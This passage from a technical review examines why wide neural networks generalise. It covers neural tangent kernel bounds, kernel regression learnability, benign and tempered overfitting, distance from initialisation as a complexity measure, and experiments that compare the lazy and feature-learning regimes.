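√(2yᵀK⁻¹y / n)

They proved that this expression, plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, bounds the loss of the trained network on new data. For labels of +1 and −1, it also bounds the share of new examples that the network misclassifies. Anyone can compute the expression from the training data without training a network. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), Cao and Gu proved a similar bound for deeper networks trained by SGD, with an extra factor equal to the number of layers.

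The width does not appear in the bound, but the proof requires a very wide network. Arora and colleagues' result on the speed of training assumes that the width grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10²¹ neurons for 1,000 examples. As of 2022, the best known requirement for fitting arbitrary labels was about n², according to Bowman and Montúfar.

Arora and colleagues also showed that some functions are learnable in this way. If the labels are (β·x)^p for a fixed vector β, where p is 1 or an even number, then √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖^p for any number of examples. With ‖β‖ = 1, the main term of the bound falls to 0.1 after 1,800 examples for a linear function and 28,800 for a fourth power. But if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d, so ‖β‖ must be about √d for the labels to be of size about 1. The number of examples that the bound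 requires then grows as d^p.

The restriction to even powers comes from the kernel. The formula above equals u/4 + u·arcsin(u)/2π, whose expansion has no odd power of u beyond the first. This network, which has no bias terms, therefore cannot learn a purely cubic pattern on the sphere while it stays lazy, although it can fit any finite set of cubic labels exactly.

### Why closeness is not enough

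Laziness alone cannot explain why a network predicts well after training on true labels and poorly after training on random ones, because a wide enough network satisfies the laziness criterion and fits its data exactly in both cases.

The absolute displacement alone does not explain the difference either. Scaling the output by α shrinks the displacement to W/α but raises the largest feature norm to αB. The product W·B stays the same, and so do the predictions k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, because the factors of α² in k(x) and K cancel. Increasing α can therefore bring the trained linearised model arbitrarily close to its initialisation without changing its predictions. Displacement is informative only when compared with the displacement that other labels would need under the same kernel.

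This comparison does separate true labels from random ones. For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ over the eigenvalues λᵢ of K. The eigenvalues of Arora and colleagues' kernel matrix add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n. The quantity under the square root in their bound is then at least 4 on average for every n, while the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for random labels, as it should. For true labels, the bound shrinks only if yᵀK⁻¹y grows more slowly than n.

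Arora and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels had large components along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while the components of random labels were spread almost evenly. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster, as the theory predicts, and was extremely slow on labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the main term of the bound rose in nearly the same way as the measured test error. The experiment supports the bound as a way to rank data sets by difficulty. However, matching the trend in test error is a weaker result than matching its size, and two-class problems are easier than most practical tasks.

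Marreddy and Liu measured the alignment more finely in five-layer networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the squared label component along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue throughout training. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 therefore adds an amount proportional to 0.01 to the squared displacement. With random labels, whose squared component is about 1 in every direction, the same direction adds about 100.

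The idea that a kernel works well when it matches the labels is older than the neural tangent kernel. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) credits it to Cristianini and colleagues, who proposed a measure of "kernel alignment" in 2001. A common version divides yᵀKy by the squared length of y and by the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. In the two-point example, the alignment is 0.95 for equal labels and 0.32 for opposite ones. In a lazy network, the architecture and the data fix the alignment before training begins, but outside the lazy regime training can improve it. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that larger learning rates shift the labels' alignment towards the leading eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel.

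### Predicting test error exactly

An upper bound can be far above the real error, for example when some labels are wrong. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, the calculation for random labels gives an average of 0.76 or more for the quantity under the square root, for any number of examples. The bound therefore stays at about 0.87 or more, which is worse than guessing between two classes, even though a kernel method trained on such data can predict well.

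Exact theories of kernel regression give the typical test error rather than a worst case. They use the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over all possible inputs rather than over one training set, as eigenvectors are. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. Any target function is a sum of eigenfunctions φᵢ with coefficients vᵢ, and vᵢ² is the target's power in φᵢ.

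Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the test error with methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, obtained an equivalent one by a simpler route. In their version, kernel regression recovers a fraction Lᵢ of pattern i on average, which they call its learnability:

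Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

The threshold τ is the same for all patterns. Without a penalty, its value makes the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. Patterns with eigenvalues well above τ are almost fully learned, and those far below it hardly at all. More data lowers τ. If the labels contain noise of variance V, the average squared error on new noisy labels is

E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + V), where E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

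The sum measures the part of the target the method fails to learn, and E₀ is the factor by which exactly fitting the training set increases the error.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and a kernel has 10 strong patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. A second kernel has only 100 weak patterns. The table gives the formula's results for a target with total power 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 when there is no noise.

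| | 1,000 weak patterns | 100 weak patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability of a strong pattern | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Learnability of a weak pattern | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Test error, target made of strong patterns, no noise | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Test error, target made of weak patterns, no noise | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Factor E₀ applied to noise | 1.22 | 11 |

In the first column, the method fits all 100 training examples exactly for both targets. It learns the target made of strong patterns almost perfectly, but its predictions for the target made of weak patterns are no better than always predicting zero. The difference comes entirely from how well each target aligns with the strong patterns.

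Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the learnabilities add up to exactly n for any complete set of orthogonal patterns. They checked this on a toy problem with 10 points on a circle, where kernel regression satisfied the rule exactly and wide networks did so approximately. A kernel that learns some patterns more easily must learn others less easily, so no kernel is good at every task. An explanation of why lazy networks generalise must therefore refer to the task as well as the network.

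The error formula relies on an approximation that treats the kernel's features as if they were independent Gaussian variables. But researchers in statistics and physics have derived it many times by different methods, as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) records, and it matches experiments closely. Canatar and colleagues used the kernel of a two-layer network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, but the 0-versus-1 labels had more of their power in the leading eigenfunctions. Test error fell faster with more data in that task, and the formula reproduced both curves.

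Predicting the curves this way requires the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients, which Canatar and colleagues computed from the full data set. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, need less information. They approximate the eigenfunctions by polynomials in the main directions along which the data vary. Their method applies to kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together, including the tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, multiplied by a constant that depends on its degree. For example, a product of two directions with variances 0.5 and 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 0.05 times the degree-two constant. They proved the approximation in limiting cases for Gaussian data, and it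 was accurate enough to predict learning curves on the image data sets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet.

For a lazy fully connected network, alignment means that the labels depend mainly on simple combinations of the directions in which the inputs vary most. The network learns such labels well. It needs many more examples if the labels depend on a detail of the inputs that accounts for little of their variation.

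### How a network can fit noise without great harm

The same formula explains how a model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well. In the kernel with 1,000 weak patterns, noise raises the test error by a factor of only 1.22. The model fits the noise with small contributions from many weak patterns, which combine to match the noisy labels at the training inputs and largely cancel elsewhere. Bartlett and colleagues described the solution as the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. With only 100 weak patterns, the noise is spread over fewer patterns, the model relies heavily on nearly all the patterns it has, and the noise grows elevenfold.

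This can make the error rise as data are added. Canatar and colleagues solved the case in which N patterns have equal eigenvalues. With N = 1,000, a target of power 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the error in estimating the target is 0.6 after 500 examples and 1.0 after 900. It becomes extremely large near 1,000 examples, then falls to 0.1 after 2,000. Adding a penalty flattens this peak.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classified models by their test error as the number of noisy training examples tends to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher one, and catastrophic if it grows without limit (or, in classification, reaches the level of guessing). For kernel regression without a penalty, the outcome depends on how fast the eigenvalues decrease. If the i-th eigenvalue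 is proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1, overfitting is tempered and the error tends to a·V, where V is the noise variance and also the lowest possible error. If the eigenvalues decrease much faster, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic.

For the tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network, a = 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. Overfitting is therefore tempered, and the extra error is V/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that in one dimension, fitting the data exactly with the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network is approximately the same as joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Direct calculation for straight lines gives an extra error of ⅔V, while the formula gives V, so in this case the formula predicts the type of overfitting correctly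 but the amount only roughly.

Stopping early or adding a penalty makes the overfitting benign. Suppose both labels in the two-point example should be 1, but noise has changed them to 1.3 and 0.7. At time 2, training has fitted 95% of the labels' shared part but only 63% of their difference, which is pure noise. A penalty has a similar effect because it reduces the fit to small-eigenvalue patterns most.

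Proofs of benign overfitting without either remedy often assume that the dimension of the data grows with the number of examples, n. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result for two-layer networks that requires a dimension of about n² log n when some labels are flipped. Ignoring constants, that is about 7 million dimensions for 1,000 examples, while a CIFAR image has 3,072.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained deep networks without constraining them to the lazy regime. When residual networks exactly fitted CIFAR-10 images with some labels flipped, the test error levelled off above the lowest possible value as the training set grew, and each additional percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error. On a two-class version of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks that stopped training early came close to benign behaviour. Kernel theory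 predicts this pattern for ReLU networks, but the agreement does not establish that the networks were lazy, since joining points with straight lines and copying the label of the nearest example are tempered too.

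## Whether measured distance from initialisation tracks test error

The Rademacher bound on a lazily trained network's test error depends on the displacement and the size of the tangent features. Networks used in practice may not be lazy, but we can still measure how far their weights have moved. If closeness to initialisation explains good predictions in these networks too, those that move less should predict better. Researchers have tested this by treating displacement as a complexity measure, a number that they compute without test examples and expect to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. This gap is the test error minus the training error, so it nearly equals the test error when a network fits its training data.

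### Wider networks and wrong labels

The most favourable evidence comes from varying network width. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units and no explicit regularisation. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to fit the training set, yet test error kept falling in much wider networks. The overall size of the hidden weights eventually grew with width, which would wrongly suggest higher test error, but their distance from initialisation fell. A unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its initial weights in narrow networks and nearly aligned with them in wide ones. This may be because a very wide random layer already contains units close to every useful feature, so training has less to change in that layer.

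Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a bound for two-layer networks that depends on how far the hidden-layer weights move from initialisation instead of on their size. Of the norm-based bounds they compared, only this one kept falling as width grew, even at about 100 million parameters. But its value is far too large to guarantee anything about a particular network, so it is useful only for comparing networks of different sizes.

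In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the layers widened, the distance from initialisation stayed constant or fell, apart from a slight rise at some very large widths. This distance grew with the share of wrong labels, as a complexity measure should.

They also gave a reason to measure distance from the initialisation rather than from zero. An untrained network has not seen the data, so its error on a random sample is close to its error on new data, whatever its width. Yet the product of its layers' squared weight norms grows with width, and in a five-layer network doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. A measure based on distance from zero would therefore rate a wide network as complex even before training.

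Nagarajan and Kolter bounded the complexity of the set of all linear networks within a distance r of initialisation. Their bound does not depend on width, but it can grow quickly with r. For five layers, doubling r + 1 multiplies it by 32. They left open whether a similar result holds for non-linear networks and whether distance from initialisation is enough to explain generalisation.

### Larger training sets

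More training data lowers test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should also fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST with five-layer networks of width 1,024. They trained with SGD, one example per step, until the network classified 99% of the training examples by a wide margin. The table gives the growth rates they measured, where n is the number of training examples. The last column and the row for displacement divided by √n are calculated from these rates.

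| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls to 0.37 times its value |
| Displacement | at least n^0.4 | grows 2.5 times |
| Displacement divided by √n | at least n^−0.1 | falls to 0.79 times its value |
| Two published bounds | at least n^0.68 | grow 4.8 times |

The published bounds multiply a distance from initialisation by the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples. That product grew faster than √n, so the bounds rose while test error fell.

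Some growth in displacement is expected. In a linearised model, any parameters that fit a larger training set also fit the smaller set inside it, so the shortest distance to an exact fit cannot shrink as examples are added. For random labels, however, the displacement of a lazy network grows at least as fast as √n, and the Rademacher bound never becomes useful. The measured rate of n^0.4 is a problem because it is not far from √n, even though the labels were correct and the test error was falling quickly.

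Nagarajan and Kolter found that distance from initialisation also grew with training set size when they used the squared loss, so the growth was not a side effect of cross-entropy. Measuring distance from a different centre did not remove the growth, because two networks trained from the same initialisation on different samples also ended further apart as the samples grew. The bounds did behave better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for another possibility, that networks have unusually confident outputs only close to their training examples.

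Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, which limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem does. They constructed over-parameterised models, including a linear classifier, that gradient descent trains to a test error of at most a small number ε. Even when the class contains only the functions that training produces, any two-sided uniform convergence bound on the gap is at least about 1 − ε, which is nearly useless. The proofs cover particular constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result also leaves open whether distance from initialisation could predict test error without being part of such a bound.

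### Ranking thousands of trained networks

A correlation found by varying only the width might not hold when other settings vary. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks. They varied seven training settings, with three values each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped every network at about the same training loss, because otherwise a measure could predict the generalisation gap just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted its data.

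They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. It equals 1 if the measure is always higher for the network with the larger generalisation gap, −1 if it is always lower, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. They also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged over the seven settings. This prevents a measure from scoring well merely by reflecting one setting, such as depth.

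The table compares distance from initialisation with weight size and with the best sharpness measure. Sharpness is how easily small changes to the weights damage the fit to the training data.

| Setting varied | Distance from initialisation | Size of the weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.516 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.762 |
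| Depth | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.269 |
| Average over settings | −0.341 | 0.052 | 0.516 |
| All pairs of networks | −0.263 | 0.073 | 0.484 |

Distance from initialisation ranked only about 37% of all pairs of networks correctly by generalisation gap, which is worse than chance. Networks that had moved further usually generalised better. One reason is that more dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduced the gap and also pushed the weights further from their starting values. Higher learning rates had a similar effect. The correlation between distance and the gap was still negative among networks trained without weight decay, so it cannot be explained only by weight decay pulling the weights away from the initialisation and towards zero.

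The negative correlation for width seems to contradict the earlier findings, but it is weak, and width had little consistent effect on the gap over the range tested. All the networks were fairly small image classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can only suggest causes.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory should predict correctly in every situation it covers, and that averages hide failures to do so. They trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying learning rate, depth, width, data set and training set size. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one setting, over ten random seeds each, and recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. They discarded comparisons in which the gap changed too little to distinguish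 from noise. Each of the 24 measures, including two plain distances from initialisation divided by √n, was wrong every time in at least one comparison.

Most of the measures predicted the effect of more training data. Width hardly changed the generalisation gap, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. When only the learning rate varied, measures based on weight norms did better than others, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study. The two studies are not directly comparable, since most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of these did.

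Even a strong correlation between distance from initialisation and test error would not show that small distance causes good predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that finds the smallest weights separating two classes by a fixed margin. The size of those weights gives a valid bound on test error. But doubling them after training changes no prediction, so their size reflects how hard the data are to separate and does not itself affect test error.

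### Putting trained weights back

Resetting experiments test more directly whether the movement of the weights matters. Researchers train a network, return some of its weights to their initial values, and measure the accuracy again without further training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) did this one layer at a time. According to the summary in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), the later layers of common image classifiers moved a long way during training, but resetting them reduced accuracy only slightly. Resetting the layers nearest the input reduced it much more. The distance a layer moves is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on that layer's training, and the total distance from initialisation includes movement that has little effect on accuracy.

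Li and Banerjee (2021), in *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks of widths from 10 to 100,000 on 10,000 MNIST images and sorted the individual weights by how far they had moved. Most weights, which they called "lazy", had barely moved, while a small number of "active" weights had changed a good deal.

When Li and Banerjee reset only the most active 0.1% of the weights to their random starting values, test accuracy fell at every width. Accuracy was usually lowest when they reset about 10%, then rose again, especially in wide networks, until all the weights were reset. A partly reset network can thus perform worse than a completely random one, probably because the remaining trained weights no longer suit the weights around them. Li and Banerjee also did the opposite, keeping the most active weights and resetting all the others. In the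 two-layer network of width 100,000, keeping about 10% of the trained weights was enough to recover full accuracy.

Such reliance on a minority of the weights does not look like the lazy regime, but the training method made large movements likely. Li and Banerjee used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate was 0.1, while the initial weights of the widest network were typically about 0.003. Networks of the same width might well stay lazy if trained with much smaller steps.

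### How long a network depends on its starting point

If training ends at the solution nearest the start, a different start should generally lead to a different solution. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by training residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the random initial weights set at 25 different scales. They averaged test accuracy over ten random seeds at each scale and called the difference between the best and worst averages "initialisation memory".

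The results for a nine-layer network depended heavily on the training method. All runs in the table used batches of 128 images.

| Training method | Initialisation memory, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmented images | 0.0 |

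With SGD at the low learning rate, every network exceeded 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial scale to 58.6% at the largest. The well-tuned method reached 94.2% test accuracy at batch size 128. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, so larger initial weights hardly change a network's output but make each step smaller relative to the weights. The networks with the largest initial weights therefore probably moved least relative to the size of those weights, but they generalised worst.

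Training for longer did not remove the dependence. Extending the low-rate SGD runs from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the spread almost unchanged. Das and colleagues propose measuring time by the accumulated strength of whatever pushes the network away from its starting point. They define three such clocks, where η is the learning rate at each step, b the batch size and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights:

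- for the randomness of SGD, the sum of η² over all steps, divided by b;
- for the penalty on large weights, λ times the sum of η;
- for optimisers such as Adam, the sum of η.

A tenfold higher learning rate makes the SGD clock run 100 times faster, whereas going from 300 to 5,000 passes increases its reading only 17-fold. The penalty alone multiplies the initial weights by e^(−t), where t is the reading of the penalty clock. In the run with the strong penalty, about 100,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.005 and λ = 0.01 give a t of about 5, which would leave less than 1% of the initial weights. When Das and colleagues plotted sensitivity to the initial scale against the SGD and Adam clocks, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided.

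If almost nothing of a network's initial weights remains after training, the network has moved a distance at least roughly equal to the norm of those weights, so it cannot be lazy in the sense of staying near its initialisation. This is evidence against the claim that practical networks generalise because they stay close to initialisation, at least for image classifiers trained with standard methods, but it covers only residual networks on one small data set. The measure also detects dependence on the scale of the initial weights, but not on their particular random values.

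### Following the tangent kernel along the training path

Two theories from 2026 keep the tangent features but do not assume that the parameters stay near their starting values. One of them follows the kernel as it changes, starting from an identity that holds for any smooth network under gradient flow. At each moment, the output for a test input changes by a sum over the training examples of each example's current error signal times its current kernel value with the test input. Adding these changes to the initial output gives the final prediction. Domingos derived a formula of this kind in 2020, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended it to the average output of networks trained with SGD or Adam, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. The formula holds whether the trained network predicts well or badly, so it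 does not explain generalisation by itself.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, split the possible patterns of training error into a "signal channel", made up of patterns that lower the loss at some point during training, and a "reservoir" of those that never do. They proved that the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. A pattern that never lowers the loss never moves the parameters, and predictions change only when the parameters move.

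They also proved that, for the squared loss under gradient flow, the total change in the test outputs equals a fixed matrix times the total change in the training outputs, however much the kernel changes. If the kernel is frozen, this matrix reduces to the one in kernel regression. In their experiment, the kernel changed by 4.8 times its initial size, far outside the lazy regime. The predicted changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones and a relative error of 0.165. Computing the matrix requires the tangent features of the test inputs throughout training, so the theorem describes how a finished run generalised but cannot predict this beforehand.

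For the squared loss, a pattern of label errors lies in the reservoir only if training leaves it unfitted, which limits what the reservoir explains about fitted noise. A network that fits wrong labels exactly, as in the random-label experiment, has moved them into the signal channel, where they can affect predictions. Litman and Guo's account of that case relies on SGD. Real patterns push the parameters in a consistent direction, so their effect on test outputs grows in proportion to the training time T, while the effect of noise grows only as T/√n plus a random-walk term of order √(ηT/b). This result assumes bounded gradient noise and that replacing training examples changes the gradient only slightly.

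### Counting the directions a trained network uses

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, ignore the path and look only at its end. They study a model trained with the squared loss and a penalty λ on large weights, and take its tangent features at the trained parameters. Their complexity measure is an effective dimension, which roughly counts the directions in which those features vary enough to influence the predictions. For a linear model it equals

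d = Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²

where μⱼ is the variance of the features along direction j. Suppose λ is 0.01, ten directions have variance 1 and a thousand have variance 0.0001. Each strong direction then counts as 0.98 and each weak one as 0.0001, so the effective dimension is 9.9, although the model has 1,010 parameters. For non-linear models, the formula also includes the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters.

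They proved that if one noisy training label is replaced by a fresh measurement, the average squared change in the predictions is at most 4σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise and d is now the average effective dimension. With d = 10, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, this bound is 0.04. The expected generalisation gap is then at most of order √(d/n), if the average training loss stays bounded and λ is chosen to suit n. Neither bound includes displacement.

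The effective dimension is small when training gathers the tangent features of many inputs into a few tight groups. Kharel and colleagues compared the features before and after training on synthetic and benchmark data. They report that training compressed the features and that the bound agreed with the gaps they observed. This compression requires the features to change, which lazy training prevents.

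The theorem concerns error on new noisy labels for the same inputs, not on new inputs, so it covers only part of what generalisation usually means. It also assumes that the trained predictions vary smoothly with the labels, and it needs additional conditions for ReLU networks. Like displacement, the effective dimension is known only after training. According to Kharel and colleagues, bounding it in advance for ReLU networks without strong assumptions about the data and training is a major open problem.

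## How networks perform when they are held in the lazy regime

Measuring how far the weights move in ordinary networks cannot show how well the same networks would predict if training kept them near initialisation. Raising the output scale α tests this more directly, because a large enough α makes almost any smooth network lazy. If closeness to initialisation explains good generalisation, accuracy on new data should remain high when α is raised.

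### Raising the output scale of an image classifier

Chizat and colleagues ran this test with VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. As in their theorems, they kept the initial output at zero and divided the squared loss by α². They trained the network at each power of ten from α = 1, the ordinary setting, to α = 10,000,000, with the same learning rate and 70 passes through the data each time. As α increased, test accuracy dropped considerably and then levelled off. The neuron activations were highly stable at large α, which indicated that the network had come close to its linearised model.

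Widening a network often improves it, so they next tested wider linearised models. They used eight times the usual number of channels in VGG-11 and seven times in ResNet-18, a residual network, which was the most their hardware allowed. They also tuned the learning rate separately for the linearised and ordinary versions. The table compares the results with two earlier methods that train only a linear classifier on fixed image features.

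| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Fixed wavelet-based features | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Linearisation lowered the VGG network's test accuracy by 28 percentage points and the ResNet's by 34. Both linearised networks also did more than 20 points worse than a linear classifier on random features. Chizat and colleagues concluded from these gaps that laziness probably does not explain the success of deep learning.

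The training accuracies complicate that conclusion. Each linearised network was about as accurate on new images as on its training images, so it had almost no generalisation gap and did badly because it never fitted the training data. The closeness argument is about the solution nearest to initialisation that fits the training data exactly, and these runs stopped far short of any exact fit.

### Slow training of the linearised models

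The linearised VGG network has far more parameters than training examples, so its failure to fit them is surprising. Chizat and colleagues traced this failure to bad conditioning, which means that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix differ greatly in size. They computed the matrix for 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues. The largest 0.2%, about ten, were roughly ten times larger than the rest, which decreased approximately as 1/i, where i is an eigenvalue's rank by size.

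Such a spectrum slows gradient descent because the largest eigenvalue limits the size of a stable step, so patterns with small eigenvalues take many steps to fit. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the 1,000th pattern takes 1,000 times as many steps to fit as the first. Images made of random pixels produced a similar spectrum, so the problem seems to come from the linearised architecture rather than the photographs.

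A defender of the lazy account can therefore reply that the experiment showed slow optimisation but did not test the quality of the lazy solution. The best support for this reply comes from a 2019 paper by Arora and others, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. According to Chizat and colleagues, it reports 77.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that avoids the conditioning problem. That is almost 16 points better than the linearised VGG network, so much of the original gap came from conditioning. It is still 7 points below random features and more than 12 below the ordinary VGG network. Part of the gap to the ordinary VGG network may come from data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which was not used for the 77.4% result.

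Lee and colleagues viewed laziness more favourably because the loss and accuracy curves of their wide CIFAR-10 network also agreed with those of its linearised model. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in the lazy regime.

The two studies are compatible. If a network matches its linearised model, that network trained lazily, but both could still predict worse than a network trained in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues chose small learning rates to approximate gradient flow, and they acknowledged that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime. Chizat and colleagues claim only that the networks that perform well are far from the infinitely wide, lazy limit.

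### Results by architecture

A fairer comparison would make both the lazy and the feature-learning network fit the training data completely. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, did this mostly with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Their main task was to sort Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes into two groups, with 10,000 training images. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and trained each network until it classified every training image correctly by a set margin.

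The training regime depended on α√h, where h is the number of units per layer. When this product was large, the test error equalled that of a kernel method with the tangent kernel frozen at initialisation. The crossover to feature learning came at an α proportional to 1/√h, the mean-field scaling. At the crossover, the tangent kernel changed during training by about as much as its initial size.

Which regime gave the lower test error depended on the architecture and the data. All the tasks in the table had two classes and 10,000 training images.

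| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected | EMNIST handwritten letters | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, each image reduced to ten numbers | Feature learning, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, best at an intermediate α |

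There is good evidence that lazy networks can generalise. Learning features hurt performance in most of the fully connected networks tested, but lazy training lost this advantage in convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images. The training sets were also small, and Geiger and colleagues say there is little quantitative understanding of how large the difference between the regimes should be.

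Their experiments also offer a different explanation of why wider networks predict better. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different outputs, and in both regimes the variance of these outputs fell as 1/h. When they averaged the outputs of 20 separately trained networks, the test error of the average hardly depended on width. Wider networks thus improved because their outputs varied less from one initialisation to another, whether or not the tangent features changed. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that wider networks generalise better and end closer to their initialisation, but the closeness need not cause the better generalisation.

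Displacement was also a poor way to tell the regimes apart. In the feature-learning regime, the displacement relative to the length of the initial weight vector was roughly proportional to (α√h)^(−0.23)/√h. If α√h stays at 0.01, well inside that regime, while the width h grows from 100 to 10,000, the relative displacement falls tenfold but the relative change in the tangent kernel stays about the same. Most of the weights in a wide, deep network lie in the matrices between hidden layers, where small coordinated movements are enough to change the features. A network may therefore have learned new features even if its weights have barely moved in relative terms.

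### A model with two weights per input

When both regimes fit the data, they differ in which exact fit they choose. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model simple enough to calculate this choice. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, in which each coefficient comes from two weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

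All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. This initial scale acts like an output scale, as it does in a two-layer ReLU network. The model can express exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but it parameterises them differently.

Take a single training example with inputs x = (1, 2) and target y = 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it exactly. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. The weight uᵢ therefore grows as e^(xᵢs) and vᵢ shrinks as e^(−xᵢs), where s starts at zero and increases until the model fits. The coefficients are

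βᵢ = α²(e^(2xᵢs) − e^(−2xᵢs))

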